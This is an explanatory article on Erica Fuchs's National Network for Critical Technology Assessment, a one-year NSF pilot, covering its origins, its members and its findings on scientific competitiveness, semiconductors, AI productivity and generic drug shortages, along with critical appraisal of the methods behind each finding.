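# Erica Fuchs and the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment

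## How the Network was created and who took part

The National Network for Critical TechnologyAssessment (the Network) was a one-year pilot project, begun in September 2022, to test whether data and analysis could help Congress and US federal agencies decide which technologies to invest in. Erica Fuchs, a professor of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, directed it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, paid for it with a grant of about $4 million. Most of what the Network produced is in one report, *Securing America's Future* (2023), which contains five pilot studies that the members called demonstrations. One compares countries' scientific output. The others cover the effects of AI on productivity, jobs and research; semiconductors; the supply of medicines, particularly generic drugs; and batteries and the minerals in them.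 The members also proposed a permanent federal program to continue this kind of work.

### Fuchs's argument

Fuchs trained as an engineer and studies how firms develop new technologies, bring them to market and choose where to make them. Much of her research takes place on factory floors. She gave Congress an example from it in June 2021, at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Building Regional Innovation Economies* (2023). Makers of advanced semiconductors for communications can cut costs in the short term by producing an older generation offshore. The newer generation could open larger markets and ease national security worries, but only plants in the United States and Europe can make it. A choice that saves a firm money in the short term can therefore hold back the better technology. It is unclear how general this effect is. Fuchs (2022), in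 *Building the Analytic Capacity to Support Critical Technology Strategy*, wrote without qualification that overseas manufacturing has a negative impact on domestic innovation. A year later the Network, citing the same papers, wrote only that it may have one in some cases.

Fuchs told Federal News Network in *A call for disruptive change in how the government assesses technology* that a firm has profit to maximize, whereas a government has to consider security, the economy and social well-being at once. She complained that nobody in Washington had the data to see how a given technology choice served each of those goals. The interviewer objected that the semiconductor industry had developed without government help after some early defense money, and asked why officials should be deciding these things. Fuchs answered that federal money for semiconductors never stopped. That deals with the history,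 but it doesn't show whether officials with better analysis would make better choices, and a one-year pilot could hardly have shown that.

Two episodes from the COVID-19 pandemic shaped Fuchs's view most, and she described them in *Turning a Policy Idea into a Pilot Project*, a podcast interview with Issues in Science and Technology. Officials had called in the five big mask makers and concluded that the country had about half the capacity it needed. Nikhil Kalathil, one of her students, instead collected postings from a trade website where small and medium-sized manufacturers advertised that they could make masks. Including those firms, he found almost twice the capacity that the government believed the country had. His figure is better read as potential capacity than as actual output, because Fuchs reported in a 2021 essay in the same magazine, *What a National Technology Strategy Is*,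 that such firms struggled to find domestic materials, depended on equipment from China and lacked skilled workers.

Officials then asked whether Fuchs could do the same for semiconductors, which had become scarce enough to hold up car production. Her team told them this was the wrong question, because each chip design fitted one production line in one plant and spare capacity on another line was no help. The team recommended a common base format for chips. *Understanding America's Greatest Vulnerabilities* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2023) compares this to the way carmakers build many models on one chassis. The team needed engineers who knew how chip plants work to reach that recommendation, since more data would not have been enough, and Fuchs has insisted ever since on putting engineers and social scientists in the same teams.

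### From testimony to grant

Fuchs presented the mask findings to the trade subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee on July 23, 2020, and to the US International Trade Commission on September 23, according to a National Academies list of her work. On June 9, 2021, she testified before the research subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology and asked for a new body devoted entirely to national technology strategy, with a strong team of analysts. At the same session, Michael Waltz, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said he would soon introduce a bipartisan bill for a national science and technology strategy and a review every four years.

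The essay followed on September 9, 2021. In it, Fuchs proposed a National Technology Strategy Agency with $3 billion a year to invest and another $500 million for operations, including 100 program managers and 100 analysts. Program managers are officials with limited terms who choose problems, then recruit and coordinate researchers to work on them. She took the model from DARPA, the US defense research agency, whose methods she had studied. The government had already tried a simpler approach between 1989 and 1999, when it sent Congress a report on critical technologies every two years. By her account, little came of these reports because nothing connected the listed technologies to a decision.

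A list also does not show that the right policy depends on the goal. Her example was advanced chips. A government that cared only about security and defense costs might accept plants in allied countries. If it gave jobs equal weight, it would have reason to pay for plants at home, and if it also cared about equity, it might steer those plants toward poorer areas.

She then came close to getting an analytic program into law. Staff of the House science committee wrote it into the House version of what became the CHIPS and Science Act. University presidents signed a letter of support, as did Norman Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. The program was dropped during negotiations between the House and Senate.

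The Act of August 9, 2022, best known for subsidizing chip manufacturing, also required the kind of work that Fuchs had wanted somebody to do. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy must write a national technology strategy every four years. NSF's new Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) must consult other agencies and identify up to five national challenges that technology might address, along with up to ten key technology areas. Each year it must review the list and evaluate how the challenges and technologies relate to each other. The evaluation is harder than drawing up the list, and Fuchs said of the whole mandate that no one really knows how to do it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, cautioned that policymakers, agencies and the legislators who set budgets would still have to act on the strategy.

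Erwin Gianchandani, who led TIP, suggested that Fuchs apply for money under one of NSF's open-ended calls for proposals. He wanted the best people from across the country, not a center at a single university. Fuchs told Issues in Science and Technology that she had four weeks, with about one to find people, two to write and one to submit. The ten-page proposal named 22 lead researchers, and the money arrived four weeks later. NSF's award record, *A National Network for Critical Technology Assessment*, lists an award of $3,998,952 and a start date of September 15, 2022.

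That same month Fuchs published a more modest plan through the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution in Washington. The plan dropped the $3 billion investment fund and kept the analysis. It proposed a pilot network costing $4 to $5 million in its first year and growing to $10 million over the next four, followed by a formal federal program that would start at $15 million a year and reach $50 million by its tenth year. She expected other agencies to supply about 60 percent of the eventual budget. Fuchs argued that the tools for finding investments that serve several national goals already exist and that the government merely lacks access to them, but she also wrote that she knew of no research, including her own, that measures tradeoffs across a broad range of those goals. The pilot can therefore be seen as a test of whether the tools were as ready as she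 hoped.

### What counts as a critical technology

In the defense authorization act for 1990, Congress defined a technology as critical if the United States had to develop it for long-term national security or economic prosperity. In the launch slides for *Securing America's Future*, the Network instead measured criticality against three national missions: the security of the United States and its most dependable allies, US economic well-being, and US social well-being, which includes health, the environment and equity.

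The pandemic prompted the change. Access to masks mattered greatly even though masks were not new. In Fuchs's 2022 scheme, masks and ventilators are critical supply chains, while blockchain is her example of something new that is not central to national needs. This wider view helps explain why a study of old generic drugs appears alongside one of experimental computing devices.

The wider view makes it harder to decide which technologies are critical, because a great many contribute to at least one of the three missions. Fuchs had asked how large a technology's economic contribution must be before it counts, and whether every general-purpose technology should qualify. The Network's members answered that comprehensive indicators are hard to build, but that one can usually measure enough to inform a particular decision.

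### The members

Fuchs co-led the Network with James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and Dewey Murdick, director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. NSF's announcement of the results, *New report identifies pathways to strengthen U.S. competitiveness in key technology areas*, gives the number of universities as thirteen. Twelve research universities appear as members in the Network's list of contributors, and the thirteenth, New York University, appears on the Network's website. The fields below follow the teams on the launch slides.

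| University | Members | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | Erica Fuchs, Lee Branstetter, Christophe Combemale, Baruch Fischhoff, Hassan Khan, Granger Morgan, Kate Whitefoot | All five demonstrations |
| Chicago | James Evans | Global competitiveness |
| Georgia Tech | Cassidy Sugimoto | Global competitiveness |
| UC San Diego | Joshua Graff Zivin | Global competitiveness |
| Indiana | Yong-Yeol Ahn | Global competitiveness, semiconductors |
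| Georgetown | Dewey Murdick | AI |
| Stanford | Erik Brynjolfsson | AI |
| Northwestern | Dashun Wang | AI |
| MIT | Neil Thompson, Elsa Olivetti | Semiconductors (Thompson), batteries and minerals (Olivetti) |
| Boston University | Rena Conti | Biopharmaceuticals |
| Harvard | Josh Lerner | On no team; professor of investment banking |
| Pennsylvania | Britta Glennon | On no team; professor of management |
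| New York University | Julia Lane | On no team; professor of public service |

Two more members were Thema Monroe-White of Berry College in Georgia, who worked on AI, and Marta Wosińska of the Brookings Institution, who worked on drug supply.

Fuchs said that 80 percent of the members had never met before that year and that only two pairs had ever written a paper together. The network was national, as Gianchandani had wanted, though Carnegie Mellon still supplied seven of the 22 members and had someone on every team.

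### How the year ran

The members had to show what current methods could do, identify the gaps, and say what funding and what kind of organization the country would need to do better. The last task put them in the slightly odd position of judging whether something like the Network should become permanent.

They chose their topics to show a range of methods and stated that the four technologies were not necessarily more important than others. The work on global competitiveness was top-down, while the work on the four technologies was bottom-up. They deliberately included three technologies that involve advanced manufacturing. Publications and patents offer a fair record of what countries know, but data on who can produce what are poor, a gap Fuchs had encountered with masks.

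Each team's first results were due after six months, by March 15, 2023. The teams were to connect their work across topics at nine months and deliver the report at twelve, by September 13. The full group met every quarter. Fuchs called the schedule "crazy fast" for academics. The public launch took place on October 24 at the National Academies in Washington, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor Leads National Effort to Inform U.S. Technology Strategy* (2023).

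NSF's grant paid for academics, but companies and agencies held much of the data and knew which questions mattered to them. Fuchs therefore went to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of research, which paid for eight workshops: one for each demonstration, one on labor and equity, and two to discuss the results and the Network's wider plans. More than 100 people attended. Each workshop ended with an hour of structured feedback on what critical technology assessment should look like. The term means analysis that helps government choose among technology investments and policies under uncertainty.

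The Network consulted many people and organizations. For the AI study, these included OpenAI, Microsoft, the Department of Labor and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The semiconductor team talked to Intel, NVIDIA, GlobalFoundries, Ford, the industry's trade association, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, DARPA and the National Security Council. The Food and Drug Administration and the generic drug makers' association took part in the work on medicines. For batteries, the Network listed the Department of Energy, staff or members of the House science committee, and anonymous participants, among them three automakers and two mining companies. The Network counted workshop guests, discussants and people who only had a conversation with a team, so some of those listed may have had little involvement.

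Fuchs expected Intel to oppose the early semiconductor results and was surprised that the company supported them. Intel's support is useful to know about for anyone who wants the recommendations adopted, but it is weaker evidence that the analysis is right, because chipmakers stand to gain from public spending on chips.

Two rounds of review followed. In the first, 21 reviewers from universities, industry and government read the demonstrations. They judged the quality of the research and whether each finding was ready for officials to act on now, important but in need of more support, or a provocative early result that called for more research. In the second, 23 people with long experience of federal policymaking read the whole report. This round was only partly an outside review. Five of the 23 sat on the Network's Advisory Council, according to its own lists. A sixth, William Bonvillian,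 was its communications adviser, and a seventh, Timothy McNulty, ran government relations at Carnegie Mellon and had been Fuchs's strategist since before her first testimony.

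## What publications, patents and company data showed

The Network's broadest findings came from existing databases of scientific papers and US patents, and from Census Bureau data on firms. These sources cover millions of papers and hundreds of thousands of companies, far more than any team could have surveyed in a year. They were not designed to measure technological leadership, so the researchers had to choose proxies for it, and several findings depend heavily on that choice.

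### Which country leads in science

According to the Network, American science was generally thought before 2023 to be more creative than China's, even if China published more papers. James Evans and his team tested that view with three measures, which the Network describes in the full text of its final report, subtitled *A Framework for Critical Technology Assessment*.

One measure of emerging fields uses a model that maps keywords and scientists, placing those that often appear in the same papers close together. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Evans co-wrote, defines an area as a keyword and its 24 nearest neighbors. An area counts as emerging if scientists already use the central keyword often, its use is growing exponentially, and the area's keywords have been moving closer together for three years.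 A country gets credit for an area when its scientists are among the ten closest to it.

Another measure identifies "prescient" papers, which combine ideas in a way that is improbable at publication but ordinary two years later. Surprise is the negative base-10 logarithm of a combination's probability under the model. If a combination has a one-in-a-million chance at publication and a one-in-a-hundred chance two years later, its surprise falls from 6 to 2, and the paper's prescience score is the difference, 4. The Network's examples include a 2009 paper on face recognition and a 2011 paper that introduced a widely used chemistry toolkit.

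The measure of disruptive papers relies on citations. For each paper, the researchers calculate

D = (f − b) / (f + b + r)

where f is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and r is the number that cite only its references. Suppose that within five years six papers cite a study alone, two cite it along with its sources, and two cite only the sources. Then D = (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that the study has completely eclipsed the work it drew on, and −1 means that nobody cites it without that work.

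China had the largest share of the world total on all three measures. The Network called these early results provocative and potentially concerning, and wanted experts to examine individual fields and papers to find out what the measures indicate. Evans added in *Chinese science is driving disruptive advance* that Chinese papers were unusually likely to score very low as well as very high, and that China's lead might be partly due to its young scientific workforce. The United States stayed ahead in work that links other fields, such as social science connecting AI and biotechnology.

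The Network took some comfort from the fact that three measures built on different data pointed the same way. That is weaker support than it sounds, because a country that publishes more papers will tend to have a larger share of nearly any kind of paper. Lockhart and colleagues later separated the shares from the rates per paper, and the picture changed:

| Measure | China's share of the world total | China's rate per paper |
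|---|---|---|
| Emerging fields | Largest | Highest of any country since 2018 |
| Prescient combinations of keywords | Largest | Somewhat low, though the best among the top Asian countries |
| Prescient combinations of journals cited | Behind | Far below the United States, Britain and Europe |
| Disruptive papers | Largest since 2018 | Falling |

The lead in emerging fields holds up better than the rest of the 2023 finding. Lockhart and colleagues conclude that China is very good at spotting trends and putting large numbers of scientists to work on them, while the United States and Europe still do more per paper to start new ones. Their main analysis leaves out papers in Chinese, so it covers only China's standing in English-language science.

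The disruption index also has serious problems. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) found that 97 percent of papers with a perfect score of 1 in one large database had no recorded references, although most of the original documents did cite earlier work. In the example above, losing the reference list would make all eight papers that cite the study look as if they ignored its sources. Both b and r would drop to zero, and the score would rise from 0.4 to 1. Lockhart and colleagues excluded such cases by scoring only papers with recorded references. But papers with only a few recorded references also tend to get inflated scores, according to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025).

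*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that longer reference lists also distort disruption scores. Lists have grown several times longer over the past half century, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of a study's sources, which lowers the study's score regardless of its quality. This distorts comparisons across decades most. Comparing countries within one year is safer, but if a database missed more of the references in Chinese papers, it would overstate China's share of disruptive papers. That share also closely follows China's total output, so it is poor evidence of unusual creativity.

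### How much the two countries depend on each other

Counts of highly cited papers depend on how joint work is treated. In 2018, China passed both the United States and Europe in the number of papers among the world's most cited 1 percent. When papers with both US and Chinese authors are excluded, China passes the United States only in 2022. The Network found that the United States and allies such as Europe together still had more of these papers than China. The 2018 date also depends on the database and the cutoff. Lockhart and colleagues used the top 5 percent in another database, with data through 2023, and found China still approaching the United States.

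The Network also drew on a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues of the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the Trump administration began in November 2018. The initiative added paperwork to joint US-Chinese projects and made them harder to fund, and some researchers in the United States faced criminal investigation over disclosure rules. Afterward, the average quality of publications and coauthors fell for Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. The declines were larger for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that the United States dominated. The Chinese researchers worked less with US partners and did not replace them with new Chinese ones, and the Network suggested that Europe was probably a main beneficiary.

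The Network concluded from this that both countries would produce substantially less scientific knowledge if they stopped collaborating. Its evidence for China is reasonably strong. For the United States, it showed how much the number of top papers falls when joint papers are excluded, which assumes that the American researchers would have written nothing comparable with anyone else.

China's lead in volume has since grown. It now produces almost twice as many scientific articles as the US, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. Joint US-Chinese papers have become less common but remain among the most cited, so the Network's point about collaboration still matters.

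### Experimental chips

The Network applied its publication measures to beyond-CMOS devices, which are experimental computing devices meant to go beyond today's standard silicon transistor technology. Researchers counted papers from 2010 to 2020 on the technologies listed in an industry roadmap. China overtook the United States in total papers. The number of papers grew fastest for transistors made from extremely thin materials such as graphene, and for topological insulators, which conduct electricity on their surface but not inside. China's papers in both areas were more numerous and more disruptive, though the United States kept an edge in the quantum physics of topological insulators.

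US institutions also remained at the center of the worldwide network of coauthors. The counts show that Chinese researchers are very active in the field, but going from a paper on a new transistor to a factory that can make it takes much more work.

### Whom the NSF funds

Although NSF was paying for the work, the Network's members concluded that the agency gives too little money to women, especially women of color in computing, and fails to fund the research with the greatest impact. They compared researchers who wrote NSF-funded papers with those who wrote other funded papers. They used an algorithm to infer race and gender because agencies that collect the actual data do not release it in a form that allows this analysis.

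This comparison group leaves out unsuccessful grant applicants, so it cannot show whether reviewers favored men. Differences between fields can also look like bias, because other funders pay for much more medical research, where women are better represented than in computing or physics. Looking at computing alone helps with this problem but still leaves out the unsuccessful applicants. In its summary, the Network nonetheless attributed the gap to "biases in the funding process", although its data are better evidence that the gap exists than of its cause.

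The Network acknowledged that other comparisons were possible, such as with all authors or everyone with a doctorate. It also reported that other scientists under-cite white women and Black and Latino authors, which would make citations an unfair measure of their work. Its main recommendation was funding for women and minority scholars in computing. It also suggested experiments to test which changes to grants work, which would come closer to identifying the cause.

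Philanthropy may fill some of the gaps that federal agencies leave. The Network estimated that it accounts for 15 to 25 percent of what US funders spend on research outside their own organizations. Foundations told Joshua Graff Zivin's team that they support risky work that agencies take up only later, but their spending on critical technologies seems to be small and to go mostly to AI, robotics and data.

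### Chip researchers' access to factories

A university laboratory can make a working prototype of a new chip technology, but turning it into a product requires tests on a commercial production line. Hassan Khan led a study of who gets to run such tests. His team read about 3,500 papers published in the *Journal of Solid State Circuits* from 2012 to 2022 and recorded by hand what kind of institution the authors worked for, what production technology they used and whom they worked with. The share of US-based papers that used advanced production technology fell significantly from 2017 to 2022.

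Khan reported in *Federal Investments in Semiconductor Fabs Should Include Researcher Access* that the United States still published the most papers overall, but authors in China, South Korea and Taiwan used advanced processes in a larger share of their papers. Khan attributed this to how American researchers get access to those processes. The cheapest route is a multi-project wafer, which lets several groups split the cost of one production run. US support for these runs is fragmented, and firms postpone them when commercial orders take priority.

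He proposed making access a condition of the nearly $39 billion in factory subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act. Companies would offer free or cheap shared runs every quarter, on both older and leading-edge processes. They would also supply training materials and ready-made circuit designs, so a small group would not have to design every part of a chip. The Network presented this as a possible cheaper alternative to a single national prototyping center, particularly if the government also upgraded existing university facilities.

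A single journal is narrow evidence for such a proposal. Some circuits work well on older processes, so using one doesn't necessarily mean a researcher lacked access to a newer one. Khan wanted the government to start by funding a survey of what academics and startups need, which would help determine how much of the decline came from lack of access.

American researchers do have some options. MOSIS 2.0's *Offered MPW Services* lists shared runs at TSMC, Intel, Samsung and other manufacturers, on processes from 350 to 12 nanometers. NW AI Hub's *Upcoming CXR Shuttle* advertises a run on TSMC's 28-nanometer process, where researchers must compete for a limited number of places. Neither offer includes the most advanced processes, the ones Khan was most worried about.

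### Firms that invent AI

The AI team wanted to know whether AI was making companies more productive. National statistics showed little sign of this, and earlier general-purpose technologies had taken decades to show up in them. Lee Branstetter's group therefore looked at the companies most likely to benefit early, those inventing AI themselves.

The group trained several machine-learning programs to read US patents and score each one on how much it concerned AI. It then used a Census Bureau table to link the patents' owners to the bureau's confidential records on output, employment and productivity. Lowering the confidence cutoff from 95 to 70 percent raised the number of AI patents identified through 2018 from 52,896 to 146,952, according to Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues in *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*. Economists who relied on keywords and patent classes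 had found far fewer, while the US Patent and Trademark Office, also using machine learning, found far more.

The Network reported that AI invention "boosts" output per employee by 15 to 27 percent, value added by 10 to 23 percent and total factor productivity by 6 to 8 percent. Total factor productivity is the output that remains unexplained after one accounts for labor, capital and other inputs. These look like margins of error, but they are pairs of answers to different questions. Branstetter and Hovy (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of AI Innovation and Diffusion*, gave the separate estimates:

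| Outcome | When a firm begins to patent AI | When it adds more AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| Output per employee | 27.2% | 14.8% |
| Value added per employee | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Total factor productivity | 8.3% | 5.65% |

The researchers compared each firm with itself over time, so a lasting advantage, such as being in a rich industry, could not explain the result. They also paired firms with AI patents with similar firms in the same industry that had none. After their first AI patent, the patenting firms had 13.8 percent more employees and 16.4 percent more revenue per employee.

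Neither method accounts for other changes that happen at the same time as the patenting. For example, a company with capable new managers might start inventing AI and also become more productive for other reasons. In *The Impact of AI Invention*, Branstetter acknowledged that his group could not confirm that the effects were causal, so "boosts" was too strong a word. Patents are also an imperfect record of invention, since firms patent only 42 percent of products that are new to the market, according to a figure the Network cited. Employment growth at the inventing firms may not mean more jobs overall, because those firms may have taken business from competitors that then cut staff.

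Almost all this evidence predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The group has since redone the classification with language models. It labeled 2,000 patents by hand, expanded the training set to about 22,000, and sorted some 7.3 million patents from 1990 to 2024. In slides from June 2026, Baviskar and colleagues still found that publicly traded companies became more productive after they began to patent AI. They had not finished updating the analysis of Census data.

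In 2024 Branstetter and Hovy wrote that AI invention increased wage inequality inside the inventing firms, but the 2026 slides show no apparent effect so far.

Separate research now also links AI to higher productivity. Tania Babina and colleagues, who measure AI investment by the specialists that firms hire, had earlier found faster growth and more new products but no robust gain in productivity. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) summarizes their newer results, which cover 2018 to 2024. Productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at firms that increased their AI investment. The firm-level link between AI and productivity is therefore better supported than it was in 2023, though much of the evidence still comes from observing firms that chose to invest.

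### Who uses AI, and who learns it

Few companies invent AI, so Erik Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford studied those that use it. The group worked with the Census Bureau on questions for the bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, which covered more than 850,000 firms. Fewer than 6 percent used any of the AI technologies the survey listed. Use was more common among firms with over 5,000 employees, among ambitious young companies and in a few cities.

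Firms that used AI tended to grow more afterward, and those that advertised more AI jobs also advertised more jobs of other kinds. At the launch, the Network put this under the heading "AI Adoption Increases Jobs, Worker Productivity". The chart below it showed only that advertisements for AI jobs and for other jobs rise together, which could happen because growing companies hire more people of every kind.

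The 6 percent figure is now a historical baseline. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of US adults aged 18 to 64 said they were using AI tools by late 2024. The difference between the two figures is not a growth rate, because the newer one counts people rather than firms.

The Network called for better official measurement, and others have since pursued it. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Trump administration has asked the Census Bureau and two other statistical agencies to study AI's effects on the labor market. Two bills in Congress would create a research hub to coordinate the work.

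The spread of ready-made tools also weakens the Network's recommendation to train and admit more frontier AI specialists, which was meant partly to help small firms adopt the technology. The 2018 survey showed that small firms lagged in adopting AI, but not that a shortage of specialists was the cause, and office workers can use a chatbot without a specialist's help. Specialists may still matter for firms that want to build new products. Baviskar and colleagues traced more than 32,000 former students of leading AI scientists and found that their presence in a firm was associated with 7 to 13 percent higher total factor productivity.

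Dewey Murdick's center at Georgetown estimated the size of the AI workforce by counting everyone in 54 occupations, some of them nontechnical, that involve the skills needed to design, develop or deploy AI. These occupations made up about 9 percent of US employment in 2019. The count includes people whose own jobs have nothing to do with AI, so it is closer to an estimate of potential AI workers. At the time, the government projected that these occupations would grow twice as fast as employment overall. Those projections are a poor guide to hiring today because they predate the systems that can now do part of the same work.

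Dashun Wang's group studied the actual and potential use of AI in science. It measured actual use by counting how often terms from AI papers and patents appeared in other fields. To measure potential use, it took verb-noun pairs describing what AI can do from the titles of AI work, and looked for the same pairs in the titles of papers in other fields. AI had spread to nearly every discipline, growing especially fast since 2015, and papers that used it received more citations. Women and scientists from underrepresented minorities benefited less.

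The group then compared these scores with university course materials in 17 disciplines. The fields where AI mattered most to research did not consistently teach it, and scientists increasingly depended on collaborators who knew AI. The Network recommended more AI teaching and more joint work between departments. Matching titles is a rough way to estimate what AI could contribute, since two papers can share a verb and a noun in their titles and have little else in common. However, the comparison with teaching also draws on how often scientists were already using AI terms in their papers.

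## What experts, surveys and simulations showed

The Network's members interviewed specialists, surveyed the public and built economic models to study what databases of papers and patents cannot show, such as whether a company will find workers for a factory it has not yet built, or what American car buyers would pay if China cut its lithium exports. Several of the resulting estimates change a great deal if a single assumption changes.

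### Workers for new chip factories

Christophe Combemale's team asked whether the places chosen for new chip factories had people who could run them. It combined federal surveys, which count workers by occupation in each metropolitan area, with O\*NET, a federal database of the skills each occupation requires. It then compared those skills with the ones a chip factory's processing technicians need. The resulting supply curve shows that an employer finds more candidates as it accepts looser skill matches.

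In Columbus, Ohio, a factory could probably fill its jobs by recruiting from less similar occupations and training new hires. In Sherman-Denison, Texas, even that might not produce enough workers. Combemale suggested looking outside manufacturing, especially in healthcare, and examined the skills radiologic technologists would have to learn to become industrial technologists. Even in a region with plenty of suitable workers, a new factory may hire them away from existing manufacturers.

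The Network concluded that the skills gap is large in many regions, but the comparison it published covers only one occupation in two metropolitan areas. The team had not yet checked its similarity scores against actual job changes or estimated the cost of training. Sherman-Denison borders the much larger Dallas area, so a count that stops at the metropolitan boundary may understate the number of available workers. Given these limits, the method is useful mainly for deciding where to look more closely, which is how Combemale described it.

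Factories can also run short of things other than technicians. *Reshoring Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Washington policy research group CSIS, reported that Intel's factories near Columbus would need 7,000 construction workers, and that labor leaders and state officials insisted central Ohio did not have them. Intel's condition may matter more. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) stated in January that the company was in trouble and that some analysts and former directors wanted it to separate chip design from manufacturing. How many technicians Columbus needs, and when, depends on Intel's plans, which skills data cannot predict.

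People were still worried about a national shortage of chip workers after the pilot ended. SEMI's *National Network for Microelectronics Education Announces Inaugural Industry Advisory Committee* cites a McKinsey estimate that the US chip industry could be short of some 127,000 people. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), from Dewey Murdick's center in Georgetown, draws on job advertisements from companies that run chip factories, which are more direct evidence of what chipmakers want than general descriptions of occupations.

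### What a successor to silicon might be worth

In *Semiconductors after Moore's Law* (2023), Neil Thompson, Besiroglu and colleagues at MIT tried to estimate the value of beyond-CMOS devices, the experimental technologies on which China now publishes more than the United States. Nobody sells processors built from these devices, so the team started with ordinary chips. They used productivity statistics and patents to estimate how much of each industry's growth came from better semiconductors. They also estimated how much more buyers pay for a processor that is faster, has more transistors packed into it or uses less energy. Connecting the two estimates let them put a value on a given technical improvement. They then applied this method to the performance that an industry roadmap projects for each new device.

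The team estimated that one year's innovations in chips and hardware raise US productivity by $20 to $40 billion in that year, and by another $8 to $16 billion as other products incorporate them. Because the gains are permanent, the team added up their value over all future years, counting later years for less, and got a net present value of $600 billion to $1 trillion. The Network gives this as a benefit "per year", meaning the entire future value of one year's progress, not annual income. As a rough check, $28 to $56 billion a year forever, discounted at 5 percent, is worth about $560 billion to $1.1 trillion today.

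The team then estimated by extrapolation that a hundredfold gain in speed would be worth more than $1 trillion, the same gain in energy efficiency about $400 billion, and in density about $100 billion. All three together would be worth about $10 trillion, because each makes the others more useful. These figures assume that people will continue to value improvement as they have so far, and that the devices will perform as projected. The published error bars cover only the economic part of the calculation. The roadmap gives numerical projections for just eight of the 14 device categories it lists.

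Granger Morgan's team interviewed experts who gave a good reason to distrust such projections. Tunnel transistors were once a leading candidate to replace silicon because simulations showed them to be faster and more efficient. Progress then stalled because small variations in the material eliminated much of the gain and were expensive to control.

Those interviews were an expert elicitation, a structured way of getting estimates from specialists where data are lacking. Morgan (2023) had completed seven by June 2023 and called the results preliminary in *Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment*. Each expert chose two or three technologies from a list of a dozen, judged how developed they were, and answered questions about their performance, cost and uses. The experts broadly agreed that nothing was likely to replace CMOS outright within ten years. Many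 also thought the model of development they had been given was too simple, and gave examples of chips that had reached the market by other routes.

The final report gives two very different costs for what looks like the same stage of developing a new device, apparently because it mixed up two scales. In one passage, about $100 million takes a device to Technology Readiness Level 5 or 6, on a scale that government agencies use to describe how close a technology is to practical use. In another, reaching "readiness stage 5" costs about $1 billion. According to Morgan's summary, his interviews used a separate set of stages, in which stage 4 roughly matched levels 5 and 6 on the usual scale. The experts thought $100 million would get a device that far, which means showing that it works alongside older silicon circuits. Proving that a company could make it commercially would cost about $1 billion,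 because researchers would need full-size production equipment to measure how much the devices vary and how many are defective.

The Network judged that funding under the CHIPS and Science Act could take only one or two devices to the $1 billion stage without private money, and it recommended spending more. Early research costs so little compared with its possible benefits that the recommendation would hold even if those benefits were greatly overestimated. If $100 million bought a one percent chance of a $1 trillion gain, the expected return would be $10 billion. If the gain were only a tenth as large, the expected return would still be $1 billion.

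The calculation does not establish the one percent. Thompson and colleagues assumed the chances of success, and nobody estimated how far public funding would raise them. The valuation also does not show that the United States has to invent better chips first, since American companies would become more productive by using chips invented elsewhere. The argument for national leadership has to rest on security or on the profits from making the chips.

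There is also some disagreement about whether Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, is ending. The Network described it as coming to an end. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor R&D Programs* (2025) maintains that it continues, while promoting new designs, materials and packaging as ways to go further. The disagreement matters because a replacement for ordinary chips adds less the longer those chips keep improving.

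### Why old drugs run short

Better ways to make generic drugs already exist. One is continuous manufacturing, in which ingredients flow steadily through the equipment instead of being processed in separate batches. Brookings (2023), summarizing the drug team's March workshop, noted that regulators had approved a handful of branded drugs made this way but no generics.

Rena Conti and Marta Wosińska traced this to how the market works. Competition keeps generic prices low, and a firm that becomes more reliable cannot charge much for that reliability. Patients and hospitals suffer most of the harm when a drug runs out, so the manufacturer has too little reason to pay to prevent shortages. Experts at the workshop estimated that switching would cost each firm at least $3.5 to $5 million and that reaching full production would take about three years.

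The data fit this account reasonably well. Sterile injectables, which are hard to make, account for 22 percent of the roughly 4,600 drugs on the market but 58 percent of those in shortage. On average, a drug in shortage has two or fewer manufacturers and sells at a low price. Duke-Margolis' *Considerations for FDA's New Advanced Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Programs* likewise names manufacturing quality problems as the leading cause of shortages, especially for older generics that are complex to make.

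None of this shows that new equipment would prevent shortages more cheaply than keeping larger stocks. The Network asked for research comparing such policies, and Conti and Wosińska's *Biopharmaceutical Technology Area Summary* described the technology as one part of a wider policy change. A nonprofit in Missouri is now trying out part of the idea. BioSpace's *Nonprofit Aims To Modernize Manufacturing by Clearing Capital Hurdle* describes its plan to test whether help with the upfront cost makes US production of drug ingredients safer and more efficient. Even if it does, a manufacturer will still have to cover its costs at generic drug prices once the grant is spent.

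Baruch Fischhoff's group studied how the public might react to such policies. It interviewed seven experts, then surveyed physicians, pharmacists and 100 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 100 adults, 42 percent had experienced a shortage of an officially listed drug or knew someone who had. That figure is a weak guide to the national rate because the sample was not random, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten points.

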